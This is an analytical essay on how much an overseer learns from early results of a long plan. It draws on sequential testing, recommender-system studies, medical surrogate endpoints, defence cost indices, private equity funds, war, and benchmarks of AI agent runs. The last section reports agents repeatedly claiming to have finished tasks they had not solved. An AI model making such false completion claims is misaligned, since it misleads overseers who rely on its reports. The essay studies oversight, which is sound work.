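An overseer can become more confident that a plan will succeed without learning much about whether it was a good plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and all ten must succeed. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 if the plan is good and 0.8 if it is bad, and the overseer starts out 60% sure that the plan is good. The chance of completing it is then

0.6 × 0.9^10 + 0.4 × 0.8^10 = 0.25

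After five successes, the chance of completion is 0.52. It has doubled, and an overseer could easily take this as a vindication of the planner. But five steps are now finished and can no longer fail. If the overseer had learned nothing and still put the probability of a good plan at 60%, the chance of completing the remaining five steps would be

0.6 × 0.9^5 + 0.4 × 0.8^5 = 0.49

So about 0.23 of the rise is progress, and only about 0.03 comes from learning that the plan is likelier to be good.

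Each success has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so five of them raise the overseer's probability that the plan is good from 60% to 73%. This raises the chance of completion only a little, because even a good plan gets through five more steps only 59% of the time, and a bad one does so 33% of the time.

When early steps succeed, the chance of completion rises partly through progress and partly through learning, and the split depends on how much harder the steps are for a bad plan. If good plans succeed at 95% of steps and bad plans at 50%, five successes make the overseer 97% sure that the plan is good. The chance of completion then rises from 0.36 to 0.75, and about 70% of that rise comes from learning. An overseer who wants to learn from the early steps therefore needs them to be steps at which bad plans often fail.

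A failed step ends the plan in this example, so the overseer never sees a failure while there is still a decision to make. If the force can repeat a failed step, the overseer can also learn from failures, which are much stronger evidence than successes. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.2, or one half, so it takes about six successes to offset one. Suppose five steps are done, but one of them took two attempts. The plan is half finished, yet the probability that it is good is 57%, slightly lower than at the start.

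Progress counts in the decision to continue because it leaves less to do. It shouldn't count when the command decides whether to give the same planner another campaign, since that campaign starts again at step one. Only the modest rise from 60% to 73% carries over, and about half of that rise should be credited to the planner if competence and luck vary equally.

### How many reviews a verdict takes

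During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs and counting which did better. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance at, say, 1,000. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this might be wasteful, since a seasoned ordnance officer could see the answer after a few hundred. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis worked on the problem without completely solving it, then took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald (1945) published the solution, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

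In this test, the overseer multiplies the likelihood ratios of the results as they come in. After each result, it accepts that the plan is good if the product is above (1 − β)/α, accepts that it is bad if the product is below β/(1 − α), and otherwise waits for another result. α is the tolerated chance of accepting a bad plan, and β is the tolerated chance of rejecting a good one. With both at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. A command that began 60% sure its plan was good would finish either 97% or 7% sure.

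Evidence can build up slowly, as it does at the port. If the command knows that a good plan would be direct, each month held multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 1.5 and each month lost divides them by 1.5, so it only needs to track the difference between the two counts. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*, study the same rule for a biased coin, which is tossed until heads lead tails, or tails lead heads, by a set number. Keeping both error rates under 5% at the port requires a lead of eight months, which takes 37 months on average to reach, but the campaign lasts only twelve. A good plan would reach that lead within the year only about 9% of the time.

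The distance gained each month is more informative than a count of good and bad months, but it may not be enough either. Suppose the difference between a good and a bad plan shifts each month's result by d standard deviations of the monthly noise. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, give formulas from which the average number of reviews, with both error rates equal to α, works out as

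2 × (1 − 2α) × ln((1 − α)/α) / d²

With d = 0.3 and α = 5%, this comes to about 59 monthly reviews, or almost five years. If the command had fixed the number of reviews in advance, it would have needed about 120. So Schuyler was right that watching the results as they come in saves a lot of firing. But Doerks and colleagues prove that, when the two error rates are equal, the saving is between 36% and 75% and gets close to 75% only at extremely low error rates.

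A cleverer way of reading the same twelve reports wouldn't help the command enough to matter. As Pabbaraju and colleagues recount, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. Their result assumes two definite hypotheses and independent months, which are more favorable conditions than the command would have in most real campaigns.

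The figure of 59 is slightly low because the formula assumes that the command stops when the product is exactly on the limit, while a monthly result usually carries it past. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) ties the gap between Wald's bound and the actual length of his test to the spread of this overshoot. The overshoot was large in a QuantEcon simulation with very informative observations, where the test stopped after an average of 1.59 observations and had error rates of 1.2% and 2.2% against targets of 5% and 10%. With d = 0.3, each month adds so little that the overshoot is small, so the command would need a few more reviews than 59 and would make slightly fewer errors than it had allowed for.

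With only twelve reviews, the command could wait until the end of the year and pick the hypothesis that fits better, but it would be wrong 30% of the time. It could instead run Wald's test with looser limits, but to bring the average length down to twelve reviews it would have to accept error rates of about 25%, and some campaigns would still end without a verdict.

Better measurement helps more than patience, because the number of reviews needed falls with the square of the shift, d. Doubling d from 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations cuts the average from 59 reviews to about 15, and a shift of about two thirds of a standard deviation would cut it to 12.

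The steps of the ten-step plan are no more informative. *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) gives the corresponding formula for outcomes that are either successes or failures, in small drug trials. If steps succeed at a rate of 0.9 in a good plan and 0.8 in a bad one, telling the two apart with 5% errors takes an average of about 60 steps when the plan is bad and 72 when it is good.

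All these figures assume that quality shows equally in every month. If a year's results contain the same total evidence as twelve shifts of 0.3, but with k = 2, the AUROC after six months is 0.55, so the command knows barely more than it did on the first day.

### The Value of Progressive Feedback

Online platforms face the overseer's problem thousands of times over, which has let researchers measure how much early results help. Spotify, the audio streaming company, wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to two months later. If it waited two months to identify them, the answer would come too late to be useful for new shows. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people who worked at Spotify, introduces a method that uses each day of listening data as it arrives.

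The paper treats the task as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about the ones it chooses. The system's regret is the average reward it loses by not choosing the best option. A show's true reward, which corresponds to a plan's quality, is the average listening the show would produce over the full period.

The Value of Progressive Feedback is the mutual information between the true reward and the outcomes seen so far, including partly revealed ones, given that the system already knows every completed outcome. Mutual information is the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. So the measure compares two observers, one who has only finished two-month records and one who also has the unfinished ones, and asks how much less uncertain the second is about the show. When everything is normally distributed, it equals

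½ × ln(variance without the unfinished records / variance with them)

It does not depend on which shows the system recommends, because it assumes that both observers see how every past user would have responded to the show.

The simplest case has one early outcome and one final outcome, with a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, the Value of Progressive Feedback is 0. If ρ is 1, the system can act as though there were no delay. As ρ increases from 0 to 1, the value rises slowly at first. After the system has seen any number of early outcomes for a show but no final ones, its remaining uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, is √(1 − ρ²) times its initial value. This is a reduction of only 13% when ρ is 0.5, and of 56% when ρ is 0.9.

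The same measure applies to the late-payoff model. If nothing has finished yet, it equals ½ × ln(1 + R × s^(2k+1)), where R is the precision of a whole plan's results divided by the precision of the overseer's initial belief. With R = 10, an overseer halfway through a plan has removed 59% of its uncertainty about quality if k = 0, but only 13% if k = 2.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their system's expected regret is at most

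exp(−Value of Progressive Feedback) × (the bound for a system that waits for final rewards)

plus a small rounding term. For normal distributions, the exponential is the ratio of the two remaining standard deviations, so removing half the uncertainty halves the bound. This limits how badly the system can do, and the actual gain could be larger or smaller.

### How the filter works

The method starts with the average listening on each day for past shows and a table of how listening on each pair of days varied together. The table might show that shows with many returning listeners on day three also tended to have many on day fifty. The system treats each new show as a draw from the same population as the past shows, with its own unknown average for every day.

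A Gaussian filter updates the system's estimates as each day of listening data arrives. Somebody who listened yesterday is more likely to listen today, so treating each of a listener's days as independent evidence would make the estimates seem more precise than they are. The filter therefore first works out the part of the new day that the same listener's earlier days do not predict. It adds the precision of this part to the precision of the current estimates, just as precisions were added to get the information share, and then shifts the estimates towards the new observation. Because the table links the days, a result on day three also changes the forecasts for days four to sixty.

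The system chooses a show by Thompson sampling: it draws a random value for each show from its current probability distribution for that show, then recommends the one with the highest draw. A show whose value is uncertain sometimes gets a high draw, so the system tries it.

The researchers first tested this on simulated data, with 20 options and 25 outcomes that arrived one per period. They varied how closely an option's outcomes were related and averaged the results over 500 runs. The method's advantage over one that waited for the full reward grew as the outcomes became more closely related. The log ratio of the two methods' regrets followed roughly the same curve over time as the Value of Progressive Feedback. Both methods knew the true distribution of options, so the experiment mainly confirms the theory.

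The Spotify data are harder. They contain 8.77 million listening records, each covering the 60 days after someone discovered a podcast. The researchers fitted the average path and the table on 200 shows from late 2021 and tested the method on 200 shows from early 2022. Predictions were fairly accurate after ten days. In simulations using these records, the method accumulated only slightly more regret than an imaginary system that got all 60 days of data immediately. A system that used only second-day returns never settled on the best shows, and one that waited for the full 60 days of data did about as badly until day 60. In another simulation, where a new show replaced the oldest every day, the method's total regret was less than half that of either alternative.

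### The Spotify test

Spotify then tested the method in a two-month trial involving hundreds of millions of users. The trial changed only the ranking of a shelf of podcasts that were new to the user. Both versions multiplied the chance that a user would try a show by the number of days they were expected to listen to it over the following 60. The control version estimated those listening days using only data from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, while the new version used the filter.

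| Change compared with the control version, per recommendation shown | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users trying the show | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days | more than +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | more than +50% | more than +10% |

The new version showed new podcasts only 2.15% more often than the other version. The gain came from which new podcasts it showed and to whom. The filter moved recommendations away from the half of new shows that turned out to be worst at keeping listeners. Spotify later adopted the method for its podcast recommendations.

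These are very large effects for a test of this kind, but the control version was a weak baseline for new shows. It had no finished records for them and gave them all the same default estimate of lasting appeal, so the trial compared early evidence with almost no evidence. It didn't test how close ten days of listening come to sixty, and the simulations are better evidence on that question. The 7% for all shows is probably a better guide to how much early results add when the overseer already has some finished ones.

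### What a single campaign lacks

Spotify has several advantages over the command at the port. Listening counts towards the reward from the first day, so some of the payoff has already arrived when the system makes its early predictions. Spotify also has many listeners, with a median of 5,800 records per show. If a thousand people have each listened long enough to provide 3% of the evidence in a full record, together they provide as much evidence as thirty full records. The command has only one relief force, so it has no other records to combine with its 3%.

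The past shows matter even more. Zhang and colleagues repeated the simulation without the fitted average path and table, so the filter started from an uninformative guess that treated the days as unrelated. It then did about as well as the system that waited. The early results were the same as before, but the filter now had no information linking them to the later ones.

For twelve months, a table like Spotify's has 78 distinct entries, and estimating them without further assumptions takes at least thirteen past campaigns. The command would be lucky to have records of three finished campaigns by the same planner. Its staff could manage with fewer records by assuming a simple structure, such as neighbouring months resembling each other more than distant ones. But they would then be relying on their own judgement about how good plans unfold, and the planner's opacity makes that judgement doubtful.

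Even a long record helps only if the link between early and final results holds. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that receive an intermediate state immediately and the final loss later. If the relation between states and losses is random but stable, intermediate observations improve the best achievable rate of learning when there are fewer possible states than periods of delay. They do not improve it if an adversary can change the relation at will. Podcast listeners have no reason to make their third-day behaviour misleading, but the besiegers do. If they learn that the command judges its campaign by ground held, they can let it take villages that do not matter.

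## Which early measures predict the final result

For the command at the port, ground held is the leading indicator, an early measure that an overseer uses to predict the final result. Statisticians call such a measure a surrogate. Medical researchers have studied surrogates closely because tracking a fall in blood pressure instead of deaths may shorten a trial from ten years to ten weeks.

### Prentice's criterion

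It is tempting to accept any early measure that correlates well with the final result. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for much more. He required that a test for a difference between treatments on the early measure also be a valid test for a difference in the final result. In practice this comes down to a condition on forecasts:

probability of the final result, given the indicator and the treatment = probability of the final result, given the indicator alone

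If blood pressure is a surrogate for heart disease, a doctor who has a patient's full blood-pressure record shouldn't be able to improve her forecast by learning which pill the patient took, because blood pressure has to reflect the pill's whole effect on heart disease. Blood pressure must also be related to heart disease in the first place.

For an overseer, the plan corresponds to the pill, and ground gained or lost fails the test because knowing more about the plan still changes the forecast. After the same loss of ground in the first month, the command gave its plan a 50% chance if it knew that a good plan would be direct, and a 64% chance if it knew that a good plan would be yielding.

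A treatment can violate the criterion by affecting the final result other than through the indicator. A cancer drug may shrink tumours but also be toxic enough to kill patients, so judging it by tumour size alone would make it look better than it is.

The criterion also depends on which treatments the trial compares. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in one comparing cholesterol drugs. He considered it impractical to look for one surrogate that works for all treatments. Similarly, if ground gained predicted victory in a hundred past campaigns, that would support using it to judge similar plans, but an AI planner may write different ones.

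Even a sensible indicator can be hard to define. Prentice discussed comparing screening programmes by cases of advanced breast cancer instead of deaths from breast cancer. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that a woman with an advanced cancer has the same risk whether or not she was screened. Widening the definition helps with the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet. The command has a similar choice when it decides whether "lost ground" means any village or only the river crossing.

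### The arrhythmia trial

Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope that the drugs would also prevent deaths. To test this, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first tried three drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed to a drug or a placebo.

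The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the deaths after an average of ten months as 56 of 730 patients (7.7%) on two of the drugs and 22 of 725 (3.0%) on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The drugs had already suppressed extra heartbeats in every patient in the comparison, which was the early result the doctors wanted. But the drugs also had another effect that killed people, and the investigators still did not know what it was when they published the final figures.

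The correlation between extra heartbeats and death was also real, but it described differences between patients. Doctors had mistakenly used it to predict what would happen if a drug changed the beats. A commander can make the same mistake by judging a plan by how much ground it holds. Forces that hold ground may win more often because they are strong, but a plan that holds ground by committing every reserve in the first month leaves the force weaker, even though it looks strong.

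### The surrogate index and the Netflix test

A plan can bypass one indicator more easily than it can bypass ten. In *The surrogate index*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2019, Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore combine many early measures into a single prediction. An analyst takes past records that contain both the early measures and the final result, and fits a formula μ that predicts the final result from the early measures S and background facts X. She then applies it to everyone in a new randomised experiment:

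estimated long-term effect = average μ(S, X) among the treated − average μ(S, X) among the untreated

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions. Assignment to treatment must be as good as random once the analyst takes X into account. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. The relation between the early measures and the final result must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment, an assumption economists call comparability.

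Adding measures makes the second assumption more believable, but *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the assumption can fail even when the whole effect passes through the measures. Suppose people with more free time watch more in their first two weeks and also stay subscribed longer. The old records will then show a correlation between heavy viewing and staying subscribed. If a new feature raises viewing without giving anyone more free time, a prediction based on those records will overstate how much the feature helps keep people subscribed.

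The index can even move in the opposite direction from the final result. Suppose 80% of users are loyal and 20% are thinking of leaving. A change that increases daily viewing by ten minutes for loyal users and reduces it by five minutes for the others raises the average by seven minutes. But the loyal users would have stayed anyway, and more of the others leave, so retention falls. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

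In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 past experiments on Netflix's recommendation algorithms, which included 1,098 test versions. They asked whether an index built from the first 14 days would have led to the same decisions as the actual average over 63 days.

Netflix's index used a single measure. The simplest index of this sort uses the early effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the later effect on the same measure. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes this as an autosurrogate. Netflix's version gave each of the 14 days its own weight. The researchers fitted the weights either to the same users' behaviour before the experiment or to a similar experiment, and both approaches gave much the same results.

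The index and the two-month measurement reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But an analyst who always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed with the two-month measurement about 79% of the time, because it found no significant effect in that share of cases. The 95% also looks slightly high given the paper's other numbers. The index found no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, so the two could have agreed in at most about 92.5%.

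Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit after two months, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit after two months.

Netflix can tolerate missing a third of its good ideas. The researchers calculate that it would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the misses, while two-week experiments could expand its capacity by as much as 300%. A command with only one relief force can't make up for a mistake by running more experiments.

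The test also somewhat favored early evidence, since the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average that the index had to predict. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a longer horizon and compared an index with customers' actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from the real ones. Choosing whom to treat based only on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. The early data were informative only when weighted appropriately, using weights derived from past customers.

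### Plans that take an unfamiliar route

All three assumptions are harder to rely on when a campaign reaches the port in an unfamiliar way. The command can predict how the campaign will end, but without a relief force that isn't following the plan for comparison, it can't tell how much of the result is due to the plan and how much to an easy siege. This limits what the command can learn about the planner, though it may not matter much for the decision to continue.

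It matters more that the past cases are comparable to the plan being judged. Suppose that in the staff's records, nearly every force that lost ground in its first month went on to lose, but no planner ever gave up ground on purpose. A formula based on those records will penalize a plan that gives up ground on purpose as heavily as one that loses it by accident.

The command could add measures, but only for mechanisms that somebody has thought of. If the plan works by persuading the besiegers' ally to go home, neither the map nor the ammunition returns will show progress until the ally leaves. The opposite error is also possible, as in the arrhythmia trial. A plan can look excellent on every familiar measure while using up something that nobody counts.

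The command can do better by choosing measures that any successful plan would have to affect. Direct and yielding plans treat the coast road differently, but both can succeed only if the garrison is still holding out when the column arrives. The garrison's food stocks should therefore have less path uncertainty than ground, even if reports from inside the port are crude.

In the port model, suppose that ground has a path uncertainty of 2 and monthly noise of 1, as before, that food has a path uncertainty of 0.5 and monthly noise of 3, and that plan quality affects both equally. After one month, ground is the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.59 for food. Food overtakes ground in the third month, and after twelve months its AUROC is 0.76, compared with 0.64 for ground.

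The advantage depends on quality affecting food as strongly as it affects ground. This is doubtful, because a well-fed garrison doesn't lift a siege by itself. If quality affected food half as much, food's AUROC after a year would also be about 0.64.

### Cost indices in defence contracts

Companies can check an indicator against hundreds of experiments that last two months. A campaign is more like a long, expensive project that happens once, and the best-documented projects of this kind are probably American defence contracts. Contractors report a cost performance index, which is the budgeted cost of the work done so far divided by its actual cost. At an index of 0.8, each dollar spent has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work.

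Christensen and Heise (1993), in *Cost Performance Index Stability*, studied 155 contracts from 44 programmes that ran between 1971 and 1991. They called a contract's cost performance index stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values from then on differed by less than 0.2. By this definition, the index was stable from 20% completion in 134 contracts, or 86%. Later writers turned the finding into a rule, often in the stronger form that the index will finish within 0.1 of its value at 20% completion.

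If the rule held, an overseer could predict the final cost of a ten-year programme after about two years. But Christensen and Heise say the index settles largely because it is cumulative, so each new month has less influence on the growing total. When they calculated the index separately for each three-month period, only 6% of contracts were stable, even after the halfway point.

A cumulative index can be stable and still be a poor forecast of the final cost. Suppose a contractor's index is 0.9 for work done in the first fifth of the job and 0.7 for the rest. The cumulative index falls from 0.9 to 0.73, which counts as stable under the 1993 definition. The index at 20% completion implied an overrun of 11%, but the job finishes 37% over budget.

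The index trended downward in 126 of the 155 contracts, so an early overrun was more useful as a minimum for the final overrun than as a forecast of it. Christensen and Heise report that the Navy's A-12 bomber, which was cancelled, had an index of 0.76 at 48% completion and would have needed 1.22 on all the remaining work to meet its budget. The contractor would have had to become 60% more efficient, and an overseer could doubt that without understanding the aircraft.

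Petter, Ritschel and White (2015), in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, traced the later disagreement to the definition of stability. In 209 contracts from 1987 to 2012, they roughly reproduced the 1993 result with its definition, but not when they measured how close the index was to its final value.

| Share of contract complete | Index varies by less than 0.2 from then on | Index stays within 0.1 of its final value |
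|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% of contracts | 56% |
| 50% | 95% | 76% |
| 70% | 99% | 89% |

The last column is the relevant one for an overseer, who wants to know where the index will end up. At 20% completion, the prediction is only a little better than a coin toss. Like earlier researchers, Petter and colleagues also left out contracts whose budgets officials had reset along the way, 165 in all. They note that nobody can predict which contracts will need a reset, so an overseer early in a contract doesn't know whether even these figures apply.

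The rule has been less reliable outside the Pentagon. Petter and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Henderson and Zwikael of 45 smaller computing and construction projects in Britain, Israel and Australia, in which the index often settled only after a project was 80% complete.

Novelty and length seem to make early prediction harder. Petter and colleagues found that the index varied less in production contracts, which mostly repeat a finished design, than in development contracts. *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts* (Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025) covers a small sample of 27 development efforts that each took at least five years. Their cost forecasts came within 10% of the final cost at around 70% completion, compared with 50% to 55% in earlier studies of mixed contracts.

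One standard measure of schedule performance divides the budgeted cost of the work done by the budgeted cost of the work scheduled. By the end of any contract both figures equal the whole budget, so even a project that finishes four years late scores a perfect 1. Petter and colleagues cite earlier work that found the measure useless after about two thirds of a contract. The command would have the same problem if it counted the share of the plan's orders that its units had carried out.

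Like an opaque plan, a defence development project is new, takes years and depends on a contractor who knows more than the customer. But money spent in the project's second year is already part of its final cost, while ground held in the second month of a campaign to relieve a port is not itself part of the result. The cost index also doesn't show whether the aircraft will fly, which is closer to what the command wants to know.

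### Private equity funds

Unlike defence contracts, private equity funds usually show a loss at first, even if they end well. A fund collects money from investors, buys companies and sells them years later. The investors pay fees from the start, but most of the gains come with the sales. Investors therefore rank each fund against others that started in the same year. A fund's rank can still be informative even if every fund shows an early loss.

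A fund's rank at three or four years doesn't seem to predict its final result well. PitchBook's *Predicting performance* calls early returns "notoriously unreliable" as a guide to final performance, and notes that a fund is on average only three and a half years old when its managers start raising money for the next one. Fortune's *How to pick a buyout fund* (2013) describes research by Landmark Partners, which itself invests in buyout funds (funds that take over established companies). The research found that a buyout fund's interim return had no statistically significant relation to its final value until the managers had taken in the first money for their next fund. But *How to predict your PE manager's performance* reports research by the data company Preqin that found early returns to be fairly good predictors.

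The evidence improves from about year five. Pantheon's *Private Equity Performance*, also by an investor in these funds, concludes that final quartile rankings appear relatively early, in year five for the best buyout funds. It treats it as a warning sign if a fund has not earned enough by year seven for its managers to take a share of the profits. Funds that had passed that threshold by year nine went on to earn a median return at least three percentage points a year higher than that of other funds of the same age.

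Much of this agreement between early and final rank may arise because early results count towards the final total. Richard Maxwell, a doctoral researcher at the University of North Carolina, finds that funds with strong early returns still finish ahead, even though strong returns do not persist within a fund. If the yearly results of ten-year funds were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the first five years would not predict the next five. Yet 61% of the funds in the top quarter at year five would still finish in the top quarter, compared with 25% if early results did not count.

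The same arithmetic explains part of Netflix's success with 14 days of data and much of the cost index's stability. It doesn't apply to the command, because the whole payoff comes at the end. In such cases, an early result can predict the final one only if the same thing produces both, and Maxwell's evidence suggests that this link is weak within a fund. *The Evolution of Private Equity Fund Value*, by Brown, Hu and Zhang, likewise finds in 1,400 mature funds that performance over the rest of a fund's life varies greatly, whatever its age.

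Maxwell's explanation is that managers use early success to raise their next fund and then focus on that one. Funds that do well early also take less risk afterwards, while funds that do badly take more. Because the planner behaves differently after a good start, the start is a poorer guide to the final result.

Early measures are an even weaker guide to the planner's competence than to the plan's quality. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2020) compared successive funds from the same managers. They found that good funds tend to follow good funds when judged on final or latest results, but for buyouts there was little or no sign of this in what investors knew when they had to commit to the next fund. Swedroe's *Predicting Outperformance in Private Assets* summarises a 2025 paper by Han, Klein, Ramirez and Yuan with a similar result. In private equity, persistence in performance between a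 manager's funds shows only once a fund has paid out most of its assets, which is too late for an investor to use it as evidence of the manager's competence.

In *Interim Valuations, Predictability, and Outcomes in Private Equity*, Ercan, Kaplan and Strebulaev studied the values that private equity managers report for individual companies before selling them. The history of those reports predicts the outcome better than the latest report alone. Companies whose reported value had often stayed unchanged, or had often fallen, tended to do worse later. A command could similarly examine the sequence of its monthly reports, including how often a figure repeats the previous month's.

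Fund managers supply the valuations, so an investor who uses them is partly trusting the managers' assessment of their own plans. The investor can at least compare a fund with dozens of others from the same year, whereas the command has only one relief force.

### Battlefield indicators

War has most of the features that make the port hard to judge, including an enemy who responds and a result that may not arrive until the last week. Wartime indicators have a poor reputation, mostly because of Vietnam. Gallitelli recalled that units inflated the body count, but even an accurate count would have had a serious weakness, because it would not have shown how many soldiers the enemy could replace or was willing to lose.

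The hamlet scores failed to predict how the Vietnam War would end. From 1967, American advisers regularly graded more than ten thousand South Vietnamese hamlets from A, the most secure, to E, with a separate grade for those the enemy controlled. By the early 1970s, the scores put more than nine tenths of the population in relatively secure places. In 1975 a conventional North Vietnamese army with tanks and artillery took Saigon. Even if the scores were roughly right about guerrillas in the villages, they did not measure the threat from a conventional army, just as counts of extra heartbeats did not measure the separate effect through which the heart drugs killed patients.

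Territory gained can mislead for the same reason. In the spring of 1918, Germany made the deepest advances by either side on the Western Front since 1914. It used up many of its best troops, and by November it had signed an armistice. A reviewer who judged the plan by its advances would have been most confident in it at about the time it was failing. Other armies have advanced quickly and won, so the command can't infer from this one case how often early gains are a bad sign.

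Much of the quantitative research on battle records is about when wars end, so it is less help here than its volume suggests. *Settling it on the field* (2008), for example, examines how casualties, the distribution of power, and information from the battlefield affect the ending of wars. Daily battle records now cover more than ninety interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. They provide suggestive evidence that new battlefield outcomes make a negotiated settlement more likely and that stagnation makes one less likely.

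This fits the idea that both sides learn from fighting, and it implies that battles provide some information about how a war would go. But it doesn't provide the likelihood ratio the command needs, which depends on how often the side that gains ground in the first month goes on to win.

Calculating that figure from past wars would also be difficult because, if clear early results bring settlements, the wars that last a year are disproportionately those in which the opening battles settled little. Suppose the first month is decisive in 40% of wars, and the side ahead after it wins 95% of them. In the other 60%, the fighting drags on, and the side ahead after a month wins 55% of the time. The early leader then wins 71% of all wars.

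If the command applied that 71% to its own campaign and treated the two sides symmetrically, a good first month would raise its confidence from 60% to 79%. But if the siege is a long one, the right figure is 55%, and the same month should raise its confidence only to 65%.

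## How well partial runs of AI agents predict their outcomes

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Researchers can give an agent the same task ten times and score every attempt, whereas a war happens only once. In 2026 several groups used records of such attempts to find out how early an observer can tell that a run will fail.

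### Progress over three hours

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models 77 long tasks, such as repairing a broken climate analysis or rebuilding a program from samples of its output. A run could last three hours. Every 30 minutes, a program with access to hidden tests scored the work so far from 0 to 1. A run succeeded once its score reached 0.95, which happened in 189 of 1,143 runs.

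Of those solutions, 42% came after the first hour and 21% after the second. Stopping every unfinished run after an hour would have lost that 42% and changed the ranking of the models. Hunyuan hy4, a model from Tencent, where several of the researchers work, would have come ninth instead of fourth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 13th instead of eighth. But hy4's solutions came late largely because it took 141 seconds per step, compared with 23 for the fastest model. It needed fewer steps per solution than GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished second overall. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would still have come first, since it had solved 34 of its 36 tasks within the hour.

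Only 65 runs finished more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin earlier work. Gains were much more common, but they poorly predicted eventual success. Of 693 runs that the researchers compared at half an hour and at the end, 267 gained more than 0.05 and only 60 newly reached the threshold. Runs that never reached it also kept improving for hours.

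The agents' own reports were worse predictors. Of their claims to have finished, 92% came from runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes and averaged 24 claims on each task it failed to solve. The 92% probably exaggerates how unreliable a single claim is, because the system rejected false claims and let the agent continue, so one failed run could contribute dozens. An agent that loses nothing by claiming success may also do so just to have the verifier check its work.

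### Confidence during a search

A planner's confidence might be more useful than its claims to have finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer difficult research questions by searching the web, with eight attempts at each question and up to 80 tool calls per attempt. At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability the model had assigned to its own words, another common measure of uncertainty.

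At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure to only 0.62, and combining five signals didn't improve on confidence alone. An overseer who flagged every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs would have failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

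The researchers attribute this to agents repeatedly changing direction. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over its first four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95% when it found the right man. The early figures mostly applied to searches it later abandoned. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change of direction, and the average run had 8.5.

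Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness was less than 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. For one model on BrowseComp, the researchers checked easy, medium and hard questions separately, and confidence became more informative after the last switch in all three groups. This supports their explanation, but an observer can't know which switch was the last until the run is over. The steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence might have become more accurate anyway.

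The wording of the question may also contribute to the weak early signal, but it is probably not the main cause. In the main experiments, the agent rated how likely its current step was to turn up useful information. When the researchers asked one model about the final answer instead, the signal was still weak early in the run and rose late.

Three models had higher AUROCs on command-line tasks, between 0.66 and 0.78 at halfway. They also changed direction less often, in only half of the runs. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because a command can permanently alter files, whereas a failed search leaves the web unchanged. A military campaign is more like command-line work in this respect, since a force that loses a bridge must plan around the loss. Early signals might therefore be more informative for a campaign than for a web search. But most of these AUROCs compare runs on different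 tasks, and a predictor can score well on such comparisons without using any information from the run.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two bugs in Django, a widely used web framework. The same agent tried to fix each bug ten times, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor that uses no data from the run itself could give every attempt at the first bug a 10% chance of failing and every attempt at the second a 90% chance.

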